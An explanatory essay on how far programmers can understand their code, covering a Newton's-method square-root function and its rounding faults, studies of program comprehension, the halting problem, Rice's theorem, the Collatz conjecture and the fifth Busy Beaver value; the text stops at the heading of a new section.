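# Full and practical understanding of code: can programmers understand every part of what they write?

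## What does it mean to understand a program?

A computer program is a set of instructions that a machine can carry out. People write programs in languages such as C, Java or Python, and the text they write is called source code, or code. A trained person can read source code, but a processor cannot run it directly, so another program translates it into the much smaller steps of machine code. A program may be a few lines that one person writes in an afternoon or several million lines that hundreds of people write over decades.

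A program usually implements an algorithm, a method that the code expresses in a particular language. The long division taught in school is an algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* lists the computer scientist Donald Knuth's five requirements for an algorithm: it stops after a finite number of steps, each step is precise, it has inputs (possibly none), it has outputs, and each operation is simple enough for a person to do exactly with pencil and paper.

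Programmers split their code into functions. A function is a piece of code that takes some inputs and gives back a result, and other code can use it by name. While a program runs, the machine stores values in memory and keeps changing them. The program's state is all of those values at one moment.

Judging whether a program works requires a specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do. A bug is a failure to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a phone app that blocks call centres. The customer intends to stop nuisance calls. To achieve this, the specification requires the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every few days, check each incoming call against it and refuse calls from listed numbers. The algorithm, the source code, the machine code and the physical running of the machine are layers below the specification, and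 people judge each layer against the one above it. Programmers can test code against a specification, and sometimes prove that it complies. It is harder to settle whether the specification matches the intention, because that depends on what somebody had in mind.

### A square root in five lines

Mathematicians define the square root of x as the number, zero or greater, whose square is x. The definition lets anyone check a proposed answer but doesn't help them find one. A Python edition of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, which Source Academy publishes online, uses this example to separate knowing what something is from knowing how to do it. Its procedure for finding the root is Newton's method: take a guess, divide the number by the guess, and average the two to get the next guess. For the root of 2, starting from 1, the next three guesses are 1.5, about 1.4167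 and about 1.4142.

| Guess | 2 divided by the guess | Average (the next guess) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.33333 | 1.41667 |
| 1.41667 | 1.41176 | 1.414216 |

The true value begins 1.4142135, so three rounds give five correct decimals. In Python the whole method fits in five lines:

```
def square_root(target):
    guess = 1
    while abs(guess * guess - target) >= 0.001:
        guess = (guess + target / guess) / 2
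    return guess
```

The first line names the function and its input, and the next sets the starting guess. The "while" line repeats the averaging below it as long as the square of the guess differs from the target by 0.001 or more. The last line returns the answer. The state consists of only the target and the current guess. The function returns 1.414216 for an input of 2 and 3.00009 for an input of 9.

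Donald Hobson was less sure than most people would be that a reader who has followed this far understands the program. In a comment on DanielFilan's *Challenge* (2021), a post that dared readers to learn everything the best Go-playing program knows about Go, he asked what it would take to "fully understand" a square-root routine. He asked whether one must know the mathematics behind Newton's method or may simply accept that it works, and whether one must know the proofs about its speed or only have noticed that five rounds are usually enough. He also asked about the way the machine stores numbers and the choice of the starting guess. Finally, he asked whether one must be able to give the exact stored answer with all its rounding errors and, if so, whether in binary or in decimal.

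These questions have answers, but the answers raise deeper questions. In the mathematics, for example, *Square Roots via Newton's Method*, an MIT course note (Johnson, 2015), starts with the intuition that if the guess is too big, the number divided by the guess is too small, so their average lies closer to the root. This holds for guesses above the root, but a guess below it can overshoot by a long way. For the root of 1,000,000, a first guess of 1 gives a next guess of 500,000.5, which is much further from 1,000 than 1 was.

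One needs the proof to be sure that the method recovers. If a is the target, x the guess and x′ the next guess, then x′² − a = (x² − a)² / (4x²). The right-hand side is a square divided by a square, so it is never negative, and after one round the guess is never below the root. Also, x′ − x = (a − x²) / (2x), which is negative whenever the guess is above the root, so from then on the guesses fall. Numbers that keep falling but never go below a fixed value must approach a limit, and the only possible limit here is the root.

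A reader can follow all of that and still not know how long the method takes. Johnson needs a separate argument to show its speed. Once the guess is close, each round roughly squares the relative error and halves it. For the square root of 2, the error falls from about 6% to 0.17% to 0.00015%, and seven rounds give about 60 correct digits.

The machine also rounds the result of every operation to the nearest number it can store. With an input of 0.0001, the program returns 0.0323 instead of 0.01, because the tolerance of 0.001 is ten times the input and the loop stops far too early. Whether this is a bug depends on the specification. The program is correct if it only has to find a number whose square is within 0.001 of the input, but not if it has to give the root correct to three decimals. A reader can't tell from the five lines of code which one the author meant.

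Very large inputs can cause a different fault, in which the program never stops. In the usual 64-bit format, the numbers a machine can store near ten trillion are about 0.002 apart, so the square of the guess either equals the target exactly or misses it by more than the tolerance. If it never equals the target, the loop runs forever. Under Knuth's finiteness requirement, the method as coded is not an algorithm for such an input.

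Source Academy sets both faults as an exercise and gives a correction that replaces the fixed tolerance with 0.0001 times the current guess. The correction works for 0.0001, but for 0.0000000001, whose square root is 0.00001, the loop stops at about 0.00006, six times too large. The fault therefore remains for smaller inputs, even though the program is very short and the people who published the correction were explaining this exact fault.

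### Full and practical understanding

The questions have no natural end, so any definition of full understanding has to choose where to stop. A demanding definition is useful here because it marks the far end of the scale. Full understanding of a program means knowing, for every part and for the whole, what it does, how it does it, why it is there, and what will happen on any input. By that standard, very few people fully understand the five lines above. Just predicting the result for any input requires knowing the machine's rounding rules, which do not appear in the code.

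Practical understanding means knowing enough about a program to do a given task safely, whether that is using, repairing, changing or vouching for it. Reading the table gives someone enough understanding of the square-root function to find the side of a square garden, but before putting the function into a library for strangers, they also need to know how it behaves on very small and very large inputs.

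Philosophers make a similar distinction about understanding in general. Kelp (2015) describes maximal understanding of a phenomenon as fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge of it. On this account, it is true to say outright that someone understands a thing if they know enough about it to perform some task determined by the context. The definition of practical understanding adds the word "safely" because a programmer can complete a change and break something else without noticing.

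Programmers can try to understand too much. In *Computers can be understood*, the engineer who writes the blog Made of Bugs describes trying to set up a small web service on Amazon's Lambda platform. Copying a tutorial would have taken perhaps 30 minutes, but the engineer insisted on understanding every component first, and gave up with 30 pages of documentation open and a service that returned only errors.

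Researchers who run experiments on programmers have mostly worked without a definition of understanding. Wyrich (2023) observed in *Source Code Comprehension* that "comprehension" has in practice meant whatever the tasks in a given experiment measure, so two studies of it may measure different things. If understanding is relative to a task, some of this variation is unavoidable. But each result then needs to be reported with its task, because predicting a function's output doesn't show that a programmer could safely change the function.

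### Four levels in a working system

In *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson asked people who build software for a living what it means to understand a program. Levy, a software architect (someone who plans the overall structure of a system), interviewed 11 developers, managers and founders for about an hour each. They had 4 to 28 years of experience. Levy and Feitelson read the transcripts separately and then compared notes. Afterwards they sent out a survey of 32 statements and got 56 replies, eight of them from people Levy had already interviewed. From the interviews and survey, they identified four levels of understanding.

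Black-box understanding means knowing what a component does for given inputs, but not how. This is enough to use the component. One interviewee said that most developers who call a face recognition function have no idea how it works. Source Academy's *Procedures Functions as Black-Box Abstractions* illustrates the same idea with two functions for squaring a number, which a user should not be able to tell apart. One multiplies the number by itself, and the other doubles its logarithm and converts back. But given −3 in Python, the multiplication returns 9, while the logarithm version stops with an error because a negative number has no ordinary logarithm. Interviewees said that black boxes leak, meaning that sooner or later a hidden detail matters to someone who had been told to ignore it.

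White-box understanding is knowing how a component produces its results, and people need it to change code. How deep it must be depends on the task. Interviewees said that a programmer can often trace and fix a simple crash without really understanding the function where it happens. Harder bugs require understanding the whole path from input to output.

The level that Levy and Feitelson call "unboxable" concerns the assumptions and intentions of whoever wrote the code. Nobody can reconstruct these from the code alone, so a programmer needs a document or a talk with the author. Much of this is rationale, the reasons a part was written as it was. The number 0.001 in the square-root function is a small example. Source Academy says in the surrounding text that this test is only an illustration and not a good one, but a programmer who copies only the code will miss that warning. When a developer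 leaves a project and the documents are poor, this kind of knowledge is lost. One interviewee, an open-source developer, described parts of a code base where people could still fix bugs but nobody knew the thinking behind the module any more. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that such knowledge in programmers' heads matters more than documents and specifications.

Finally, "out-of-the-box" understanding covers a component's dependencies on things outside it. An example is knowing how C++ lays out certain objects in memory. Programmers seldom need this kind of understanding, and mainly when they have to make code run faster or use fewer resources.

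Fully understanding a program includes knowing why each part is there. Those reasons are often missing from the code, so a person could read every line perfectly and still not fully understand the program.

Many of the people interviewed about how they come to understand software talked instead about avoiding the need to understand it. Understanding is hard work, and they preferred to do as little as they could. Some thought deep study was pointless when 50 colleagues were changing the same system. Some judged an outside package by its popularity or by who wrote it, and saw no need to look inside one with a good reputation. They even considered it a sign of good design if a developer could do the right thing without knowing the design. Open-source work was the exception, because without a schedule people could study the software for pleasure.

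The survey results only partly match the interviews. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents agreed strongly that there are different levels of understanding (an average of 2.45), and fairly strongly that necessary information may lie outside the code (1.86). But they barely agreed that when fixing a defect they learn only as much as the task needs (0.34), and they leaned against the idea that one can be an excellent developer without a good understanding of the complete system (−0.35). Levy and Feitelson think that respondents were reluctant to admit to learning only what they need, and that they gave first reactions which an hour's conversation would have refined. They may be right, but the interviewer, who is himself an architect and talked to people from a handful of companies in one country, may also have heard a view that is less common elsewhere. Neither method involved watching anyone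 work. Levy and Feitelson say that the sample is not representative and that others should repeat the study.

Their main conclusion is that what it means to understand code depends on its size. They write that an expert may be able to follow every possible path through a single function of average complexity, know what each variable means and predict the output. No one person can do this for a large system. When the interviewees described understanding a system, they talked instead about the main components, how data moves between them and why the designers had divided things that way. One said that a person can understand a system without knowing how to program. Where each developer looked after particular components, the usual estimate was that about 20% of a team understood the whole system well. In one project where every team worked across all the components, about half of the developers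 could handle complicated system-wide problems. These figures are guesses by experienced people, and "well" meant far less than full understanding.

### Each part and all parts

When people say that programmers can or cannot understand a program, they often confuse two statements. The each-part statement is that for every part of the program, some person can understand it at some time. The all-parts statement is that some person understands every part at one time. If U(s, t, p) means that person s understands part p at time t, the each-part statement is ∀p ∃s ∃t U(s, t, p) and the all-parts statement is ∃s ∃t ∀p U(s, t, p). The all-parts statement implies the each-part statement, but the reverse does not hold, just as every book in a national library may have had a reader although no reader has the whole library in mind.

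Limited memory is the obvious reason. In the same comment, Hobson imagined a Go program made up mostly of a huge list of rules for particular situations. A person could understand how such rules arise and study a few in detail, but there would be too many to consider them all. Ordinary software also changes. A programmer who studied a large system one component at a time would forget the early ones while studying the later ones, and even with a perfect memory would end up remembering components that colleagues had since rewritten.

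Someone who held every part of a program in mind at once would still have to know how the parts affect each other. A program with 1,000 functions has 499,500 pairs of functions, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the size of the system. Good design keeps most of these combinations from mattering, but not all. One of Levy and Feitelson's interviewees described an object-tracking system that performed below its requirements. The fix was in the part that adjusted the camera's exposure to the light, and the tracking itself needed no improvement. The endless loop in the square-root program also comes from an interaction between parts. The averaging is mathematically sound, the test compares what it is supposed to compare, and the machine rounds as designed. The fault appears only when the three work together on a large number. This is why the definition of full understanding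 includes "all the parts together" as well as every part.

Made of Bugs argues that a programmer can understand any one part of a system, but not all of them. No single human understands every layer of a modern web application, from the transistors up to the code that draws the page. Yet a determined engineer can understand any one layer as deeply as a purpose requires, because much of the source code is public, makers such as Intel publish thousands of pages about their processors, and experts can work out the rest by experiment. The article's evidence is a set of successes, some of which took massive effort by people at the top of their field, so it shows that such understanding is possible but gives little indication of how much effort it usually takes. The article also notes that the trickiest bugs span several layers, and for those it may not be enough to understand one layer at a time.

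With these terms in place it is possible to state, without contradiction, a view that many programmers hold in some form. It has three parts:

1. Software should be understandable in principle: a competent person could come to understand any part of it with reasonable time and the available records.
2. Programmers should actually understand the key parts of what they write, with help from the code and from comments, the notes in source code that the machine ignores.
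3. Nobody can understand all of a large program at all times.

The programmer Julia Evans gives an everyday version of the last part in *Get better at programming by learning how things work* (jvns.ca), where she tells people with ten years' experience that it is normal to discover they don't understand a system they have been using. The last part, that nobody can fully understand a large program, is a factual claim, and one programmer who did would refute it. The other two parts are demands. A component that no competent person could work out from the records would fail the demand for understandability, even if it ran perfectly. The demand that programmers understand the key parts is the hardest to pin down, because which parts are key depends on the task, and the programmer may not find out which ones they were until something breaks.

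## How much of a program do programmers understand while working on it?

Programmers who change an existing program usually read only part of it. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how programmers choose that part and what they understand of it. The researchers usually give participants a short, unfamiliar program and a task, then record what they look at and say aloud.

### How people read code

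Some early experiments tested memory. An *Extended Online Appendix* summarising this literature describes one by Shneiderman in 1976. He asked people ranging from non-programmers to experts to memorise two programs, one in working order and one with its lines shuffled, and then write them out. He concluded that experienced programmers group several statements into a chunk and remember its meaning instead of its exact wording.

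Chunking is the main idea in bottom-up accounts of code reading. The reader starts with single statements, joins a few into a chunk, labels it, for example as "sort", and then joins labelled chunks into larger ones until the purpose of the program becomes clear. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) compares six models of how programmers understand code. In one of them, by Nancy Pennington, programmers who are new to a piece of code first work out the order in which its steps run. Then they connect the steps to things in the world, so that a line subtracting "sold" from "pcboards" is understood as a reduction in the stock of PC boards.

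A top-down reader begins with a guess about what the whole program does and looks for code that fits. Before reading a line of a library's lending system, for example, such a reader expects it to deal with borrowers, loans and returns. Researchers call a sign that supports such a guess a beacon. A statement that swaps two values inside a loop is a beacon for sorting, and so is a function named Sort. The guess can fail because the reader can't find code that confirms it, because one piece of code fits two different guesses, or because some code remains unexplained. The method relies on familiar patterns, and even experts do noticeably worse on code that breaks the usual conventions.

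Programmers can read the five-line square-root function in both ways. A top-down reader knows from its name what to expect, and anyone who knows Newton's method will recognise the averaging line. If its name were "f", a reader who didn't know the method would have to work through a few guesses by hand to find out what number they were approaching.

Von Mayrhauser and Vans thought neither account was enough for large programs, so they combined the two. In their mixed model, a programmer can switch direction at any moment. For example, a programmer working up from the statements might notice a beacon for sorting, guess that this part of the program sorts something, and look for code that supports the guess. If the search turns up a passage that makes no sense, the programmer goes back to reading statement by statement. The model is plausible, but almost any sequence of reading would fit it.

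Most of these models describe a person trying to understand all of a piece of code. As von Mayrhauser and Vans warned, they may not fit someone who only wants to fix a bug. Most of the programs in the experiments were also small. In their table of past work, one experiment used a program of more than 40,000 lines, two used programs of between 900 and 40,000, and the rest used shorter ones, including Pennington's, which had 200. Later research has done little to fill the gap. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), a review of studies on how programmers picture a program in their heads, found that such research had declined and that its scattered results took no account of recent developments in software engineering.

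### Reading everything or reading as needed

Full understanding requires reading the whole program, and one classic experiment suggests that doing so helps programmers change it successfully. In *Mental models and software maintenance*, Littman, Pinto and colleagues (1987) videotaped experienced programmers adding a feature to a personnel records program. Some used a systematic strategy, tracing the movement of data through the whole program before changing anything. Others used an as-needed strategy, looking for the places that had to change and trying to read only those. The programmers who used the systematic strategy succeeded at the change more often.

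Littman and his colleagues attributed the systematic readers' success to learning how the parts of the program interacted, which they needed to know to make the change. The other group learned only what the parts were and what each did. But the programmers chose their own strategies, so those who read everything may have been more careful or more able, and would have succeeded anyway. The program was also only about 200 lines long, or roughly four printed pages.

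In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (1991), Koenemann and Robertson gave 12 expert programmers a program about three times as long, a 636-line text formatter in Pascal with a short main program and 39 functions and procedures. Each expert had to make one of four changes, such as adding boldface or centring the headers and footers. The experts asked for one piece of code or documentation at a time and explained each request aloud, so the experimenters could list everything each expert saw.

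None of the programmers read the code systematically. On average they looked at a fifth of the procedures, which held less than a third of the lines. Nobody studied more than about half of the code, and one person managed with a tenth. They never saw the names of about a quarter of the procedures, so they didn't know those procedures existed. A quarter is a minimum, because they often skimmed and probably missed other names on the page.

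The programmers navigated the code mostly by names. After seeing a procedure called "putfoot", several guessed that there must be a "puthead", and they were right. One added that he wasn't sure where it was called from and didn't really care. In the whole experiment, Koenemann and Robertson found only two occasions when somebody traced the execution of a piece of code in detail to understand it. Nobody opened about a quarter of the procedures. Most of those were small helpers whose names made their purpose clear, such as one for finding the larger of two numbers, but a few were complex and important to the program.

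The experts generally did well, taking between 15 and 44 minutes, but they missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson thought that most of these would have become obvious as soon as the programmers ran the changed program. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it because it did not let them run the program.

### Size and purpose

Koenemann and Robertson attribute the difference from the earlier result to program size. The time needed to read everything grows with the size of the program, while the time needed to read only what a task requires grows mainly with the task. If a programmer can take in ten lines a minute, for example, the 200-line program takes 20 minutes and the 636-line program takes about 64 minutes, longer than any of the 12 experts spent. A million lines would take almost 42 40-hour weeks.

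This argument must be right for very large programs. It is less convincing for one of 636 lines, since a programmer could spend an hour reading it. *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers* (Corritore and Wiedenbeck, 2000) also reported much wider reading of slightly longer programs. Thirty professionals were each given a program of about 800 lines for an airline database. They studied it for half an hour, made a small practice change, and returned about a week later to make two more changes. On average they opened 75% of the files in the first half-hour, 46% during the first of the later changes and 39% during the second. Corritore and Wiedenbeck concluded that programmers build up a broad view of a program over time. However, opening a file is weak evidence of understanding it, and the experimenters had set aside study time that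 an employee with an urgent bug to fix may not have.

Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas tested the claim about size more directly in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*. They asked 38 computer science students to remove every use of the ISBN from a 3,600-line Java system for a library, and then to make the system store borrowers' e-mail addresses. The students had a professional programming tool and full documentation, could run the program, and could read as much or as little as they liked before starting.

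Of the 22 students who began by reading systematically, 73% got both changes right, against 50% of the 16 who read as needed, which suggests that systematic reading was still workable at this size. The systematic readers were slower on the first change (a median of 53 minutes against 39) but faster on the second (59 against 70), so they may have recovered the time they spent on early reading within the session.

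This is weak evidence for several reasons. The percentages represent 16 of 22 students and 8 of 16. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a gap at least that large would turn up almost one time in five even if the strategy made no difference. The students again chose their own strategies. The gap also varied a lot across the study's four recording conditions. When students had to talk while working, 85% of the systematic readers and none of the others got both changes right, but when they talked afterwards, the two groups did equally well. The speed results varied too, and Karahasanović and colleagues drew no conclusion from them.

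The experiment also used a less demanding definition of "systematic" than Littman's study did. Students counted as systematic if they first got an overview by reading the documentation, looking through the code or running the program, whereas Littman's systematic programmers had traced data through all the routines. The experiment therefore gives some support to getting an early overview of a medium-sized program, but little evidence about whether anyone could or should trace all 3,600 lines.

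There is less evidence on very large systems, but it comes from settings closer to ordinary work. In *Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy*, Singer and Lethbridge followed one engineer through his first two years at a large telecommunications company. Every one to six weeks they met him, asked what he had been doing, usually had him draw a map of the system as he pictured it at the time, and watched him work for half an hour.

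He used both strategies, depending on the job. For routine repairs, he learned only the part of the code that the problem required. When adding a new feature, he spent much more time studying how the system's features worked together. He read documents as well as code, talked to people, and wrote his own specifications. Singer and Lethbridge concluded that the strategy depends on the goal of the work, not on the type of programmer. They saw no sense in trying to understand all of a program's millions of lines of source code to make a routine change under time pressure.

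One engineer can't show what most engineers do, but his case fits the experiments better than an explanation based on size alone. It also agrees with Levy and Feitelson's interviewees, who said that the depth of understanding they needed depended on the task. Full coverage, as Singer and Lethbridge use the term, is still far from full understanding. The engineer wanted to know how the whole system fitted together, which is possible without knowing each line.

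Programmers who maintain a program therefore seem normally to understand only part of it, and experts can usually make a limited change with that understanding. The evidence that they usually succeed comes from a study of a dozen experts working on one program and a few similar studies, all done before AI assistants could write or explain code.

### The interaction nobody saw

When partial understanding fails, the cause is often a connection between two distant places in the code. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, recorded such failures line by line. They asked six professionals to add a command to a personnel database, a Fortran program of about 300 lines in 15 routines. The new command had to restore a record that the user had deleted, with the existing delete command, during the same session. Three of the six finished in the 90 minutes allowed.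 Letovsky and Soloway also worked on the 1987 study, and the two studies used similar programs, perhaps the same one, so their results are not fully independent.

One programmer wrote the new command by copying the existing delete command and adapting it. He came to a line that added one to a variable called NCHNGE. According to the documentation, this variable held the number of changes made to the database during the session. He wondered aloud whether restoring a record counted as a change, guessed that it did, and kept the line.

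A different routine, which he wasn't looking at, checked this number at the end of the session. If it was zero, nothing had changed and the program could skip writing the database back to storage. Deleting a record and then restoring it changes nothing overall, so the restore command should have subtracted one. With the copied line, the program would write out the whole database for no reason.

Another line in the delete command set the position of the current record to zero. According to the documentation, zero meant that no such record existed. An experienced programmer decided that this made sense, since the user had just deleted the record, and moved on. But the line was there to turn off a shortcut elsewhere in the program, which reused the old position instead of searching again when a user asked for the same person twice in a row. Because he missed this, his version made an unnecessary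 search whenever someone restored a record they had just deleted. A second programmer found the same line so confusing that he traced its effects through the code until he understood it.

These programmers were not careless, and some of them remarked that the documentation was better than average. Each explained a line sensibly from what was near it. In both cases the new command would still have restored the right record, but done unnecessary work. This weakens Koenemann and Robertson's suggestion that running the program exposes most missed interactions, because a run exposes only those that produce a visible fault. A programmer could test the restore command repeatedly without discovering the unnecessary work.

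The students who changed the library system made similar but more damaging mistakes. Twelve of the 38 put the e-mail address in the wrong class, a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it. Seven failed to make the program store new data. Each class with data to keep needed its own instructions for reading from and writing to a file, but a student could build a window that showed the address perfectly without knowing this.

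Tools can find some of these connections. One student deleted the ISBN field and used the resulting error messages to find most of the places that depended on it, without reading the documentation. This worked because the language required each use of the field to refer to it by name. The link between NCHNGE and the decision to save the database is harder to discover this way, because a search for the name would find the line but would not show why the count had to go down. Programmers can also reduce the number of such connections by hiding the details of each part of a program from the others.

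Programmers can also misread a single line of code. In *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code* (2017), Gopstein and colleagues collected very small code patterns that they suspected of misleading people, which they called atoms of confusion. They asked 73 participants to predict the output of short pieces of code containing these patterns and of plainer code that did the same thing. Participants made significantly more mistakes when the patterns were present. In C, for example, 013 means eleven because a leading zero means the number is in base 8, but a reader could take it for thirteen and see no reason to check.

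Larger signs can mislead in the same way. The *Extended Online Appendix* describes experiments from 1991 in which Wiedenbeck gave some programs a false beacon, which is familiar-looking code that suggests the wrong purpose. It tended to mislead people about what the program did. Her advanced programmers also relied on beacons more than novices did. If that holds generally, the habit that lets experts skip most of a program also exposes them to this mistake. Reading more of the program might not help, because they have already read the misleading part and believe they understand it.

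### Time spent understanding, and forgetting

Reading only part of a program still takes up much of a programmer's day. Xia and colleagues, in *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), recorded 78 professional developers on seven projects over 3,148 working hours. Their software logged activity in programming tools and other applications, including web browsers and document editors. The researchers sorted the time into comprehension, navigation, editing and other activities. Comprehension took about 58% of the time on average, and senior developers spent a smaller share on it than junior ones.

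The figure is close to the older estimates that Karahasanović and colleagues cite, which put comprehension at up to 60% of maintenance time. Xia and colleagues' figure depends on what counts as comprehension, and they included reading web tutorials. Their logs also recorded only which window was open and what the person did in it, so the researchers had to infer when someone was trying to understand something. Even if the true share is much lower, the 12 experts who read a fifth of the procedures were not simply avoiding effort, since they spent much of their time searching for the procedures they needed to read.

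Programmers forget much of what they learn this way. Singer and Lethbridge noticed that the engineer they studied tended to forget his partial picture of the code as he moved on to other problems, so he might have to learn it again if a fault later appeared in the same place.

People also forget code they wrote themselves. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger and colleagues asked 60 open-source developers how familiar they still were with code they had worked on, and compared the answers with the recorded history of changes. They tested whether familiarity followed the forgetting curve from psychology, in which people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. The curve fitted only partly. Familiarity also depended on how often developers had edited the code and how much of it they had written, so no single rate of forgetting applies to everyone. The developers rated their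 own familiarity, and a person can feel familiar with code but be wrong about what it does.

Krüger and Hebig followed this up in *What Developers (Care to) Recall* (2020) by interviewing 17 developers about what they remembered of their systems and what they thought worth remembering. The developers cared more about remembering the overall structure than the details of the code. That is a sensible use of limited memory, since they can look up the details if the code or its records still contain them.

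## Could one person understand every part in principle?

Programmers at work read only part of a program and forget much of what they read. Even someone with unlimited patience and a perfect memory would face three obstacles to understanding every part. No general method can predict what every program will do. Some programs have more cases than anyone could go through. And nobody has yet discovered why some methods work.

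### No general method

The square-root function never stops for some large inputs, and a checker that caught every fault of this kind would be very useful to programmers. It would take the text of any program and any input, and always report correctly whether the program eventually stops. Computer scientists call this task the halting problem, and the proof that no such checker can exist goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

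The proof begins by supposing that somebody has written the checker as a function named "halts". A program is text, so one program can take another as its input, or even take itself. Anyone who had the checker could then write this:

```
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

The last two lines are an endless loop that does nothing. When "contrary" runs on its own text, it enters that loop if the checker reports that it will stop, and it skips the loop and stops at once if the checker reports that it will run forever. The checker is wrong in both cases. The argument doesn't depend on how the checker works, so it also applies to checkers that nobody has thought of yet.

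Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. He showed that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide correctly, for all programs, which ones have it. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs and whether it stops.

For example, a checker that could tell whether any given function squares its input would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a program P stops on data D, you could write a function that runs P on D, ignores the result, and then returns its own input squared, and give that function to the checker. The function squares its input if P stops on D, and otherwise never returns. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines.

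Both theorems rule out a single method that accepts every program, always answers and is never wrong. They don't rule out a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", a checker that accepts only programs in a restricted language, or a person understanding a particular program. In the square-root function, for example, each guess depends only on the target and the previous guess, so if a guess repeats, the loop never ends. A 64-bit number has at most 2⁶⁴ values, so for any target the function must either stop or repeat a guess. For targets near ten trillion, a few dozen rounds are enough to see which.

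The same reasoning applies to every real computer, because its memory is finite. In theory, one can decide whether a program halts by running it until it stops or its state repeats. But 300 bits of memory already have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. On real machines, then, the obstacle to solving the halting problem is the number of possible states.

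Some single programs present the full difficulty of the halting problem. The Python interpreter runs other programs, so predicting whether it will stop on each possible input means solving the halting problem for every possible Python program. No method could do this given unlimited memory. A person might know every line of the interpreter and the reason for it, and still lack full understanding, which includes knowing what will happen on any input. People can still maintain interpreters because repairing one doesn't require that kind of prediction.

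### Reading a loop and predicting it

Some very short programs are easy to read and extremely hard to predict. The best-known example uses a rule that DeFranco (2026), in *A Boolean polynomial operator for the Collatz 3n+1 problem*, states in two cases: halve an even number, and replace an odd number k with 3k + 1. As a Python function that counts the steps down to 1, it looks like this:

```
def collatz_steps(n):
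    steps = 0
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
        steps = steps + 1
    return steps
```

The test "n % 2 == 0" checks whether n is even. Starting from 6, the loop takes eight steps, through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. It takes ten steps from 26 and 18 from 28. From 27 it takes 111 steps, and n climbs as high as 9,232.

This function takes less mathematics to read than the square-root function. Yet nobody has proved that it stops for every positive whole number. The claim that it does is called the Collatz conjecture. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) quotes the mathematician Paul Erdős: "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems."

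*Up or down by half* (2026), a paper on similar rules, cites several partial results. David Bařina's computer search found no exception among starting numbers up to 2⁷¹, and Terence Tao proved that almost all starting numbers, in a technical sense, eventually lead to values far below them. ProofAtlas, a website on which AI agents work on mathematics, lists a September 2026 manuscript by Lech Mazur which claims that at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 in a number of steps no greater than 10.46 times their natural logarithm. For 27 that limit would be 34 steps, and 27 takes longer. Software has checked the proof, but its review is still open, and the site lists the full conjecture as unsolved.

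Nobody has proved whether this loop always stops, but the halting problem is not the reason. This is a single yes-or-no question, so one of two trivial programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no", answers it correctly, though nobody knows which. The question does become undecidable for a wider family of loops, in which the remainder after division by some number determines which formula to apply. Stuart Kurtz and Janos Simon proved in 2007 that no program can answer it for every loop in that family.

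The Busy Beaver problem shows how much people can learn about particular programs without a general method. It concerns Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Each machine is always in one of a few states. For each state and each symbol it might read, a rule determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A five-state machine therefore has only ten rules.

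In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how many steps an n-state machine can take before stopping, if it starts on a tape of 0s. The largest possible number is S(n). No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could use it to determine whether any machine stops when started on a tape of 0s, because an n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop.

The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this was the record, somebody had to show that every five-state machine still running after that many steps never stops. Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever do it. In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up a website for a joint attempt. Most of the contributors were software engineers or students without an academic post. In the spring of 2024 a contributor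 known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives a version written for people to read.

There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in ways that don't matter, so the proof needed to cover only 181,385,789. The contributors wrote programs they called deciders, each of which recognises certain kinds of behaviour and leaves the rest undecided. All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of those machines settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. People settled every machine of this size even though there is no general method.

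An earlier attempt failed to convince people, partly because they couldn't understand the code. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that left only 43 five-state machines unsettled, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, and others found its results hard to verify. The later group simplified and improved one of its techniques, which then settled more than 99.8% of the machines that don't fall into simple loops.

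Larger machines are harder to analyze, and it may never be possible to determine whether some of them stop. Nobody has been able to determine this for some six-state machines. A machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds one. Its builders know what every state is for. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms alone.

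People can also predict what a program will do without understanding why. Another machine, with 744 states, stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. In November 2026 researchers announced an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof, and mathematicians disagree about what such a proof is worth when no person has read all of it. If the proof is right, people now know that the 744-state machine runs forever, but nobody can yet explain why. James Maynard said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had also been very difficult to get any human understanding out of an earlier AI proof, on the equations of fluid flow.

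### Too many cases

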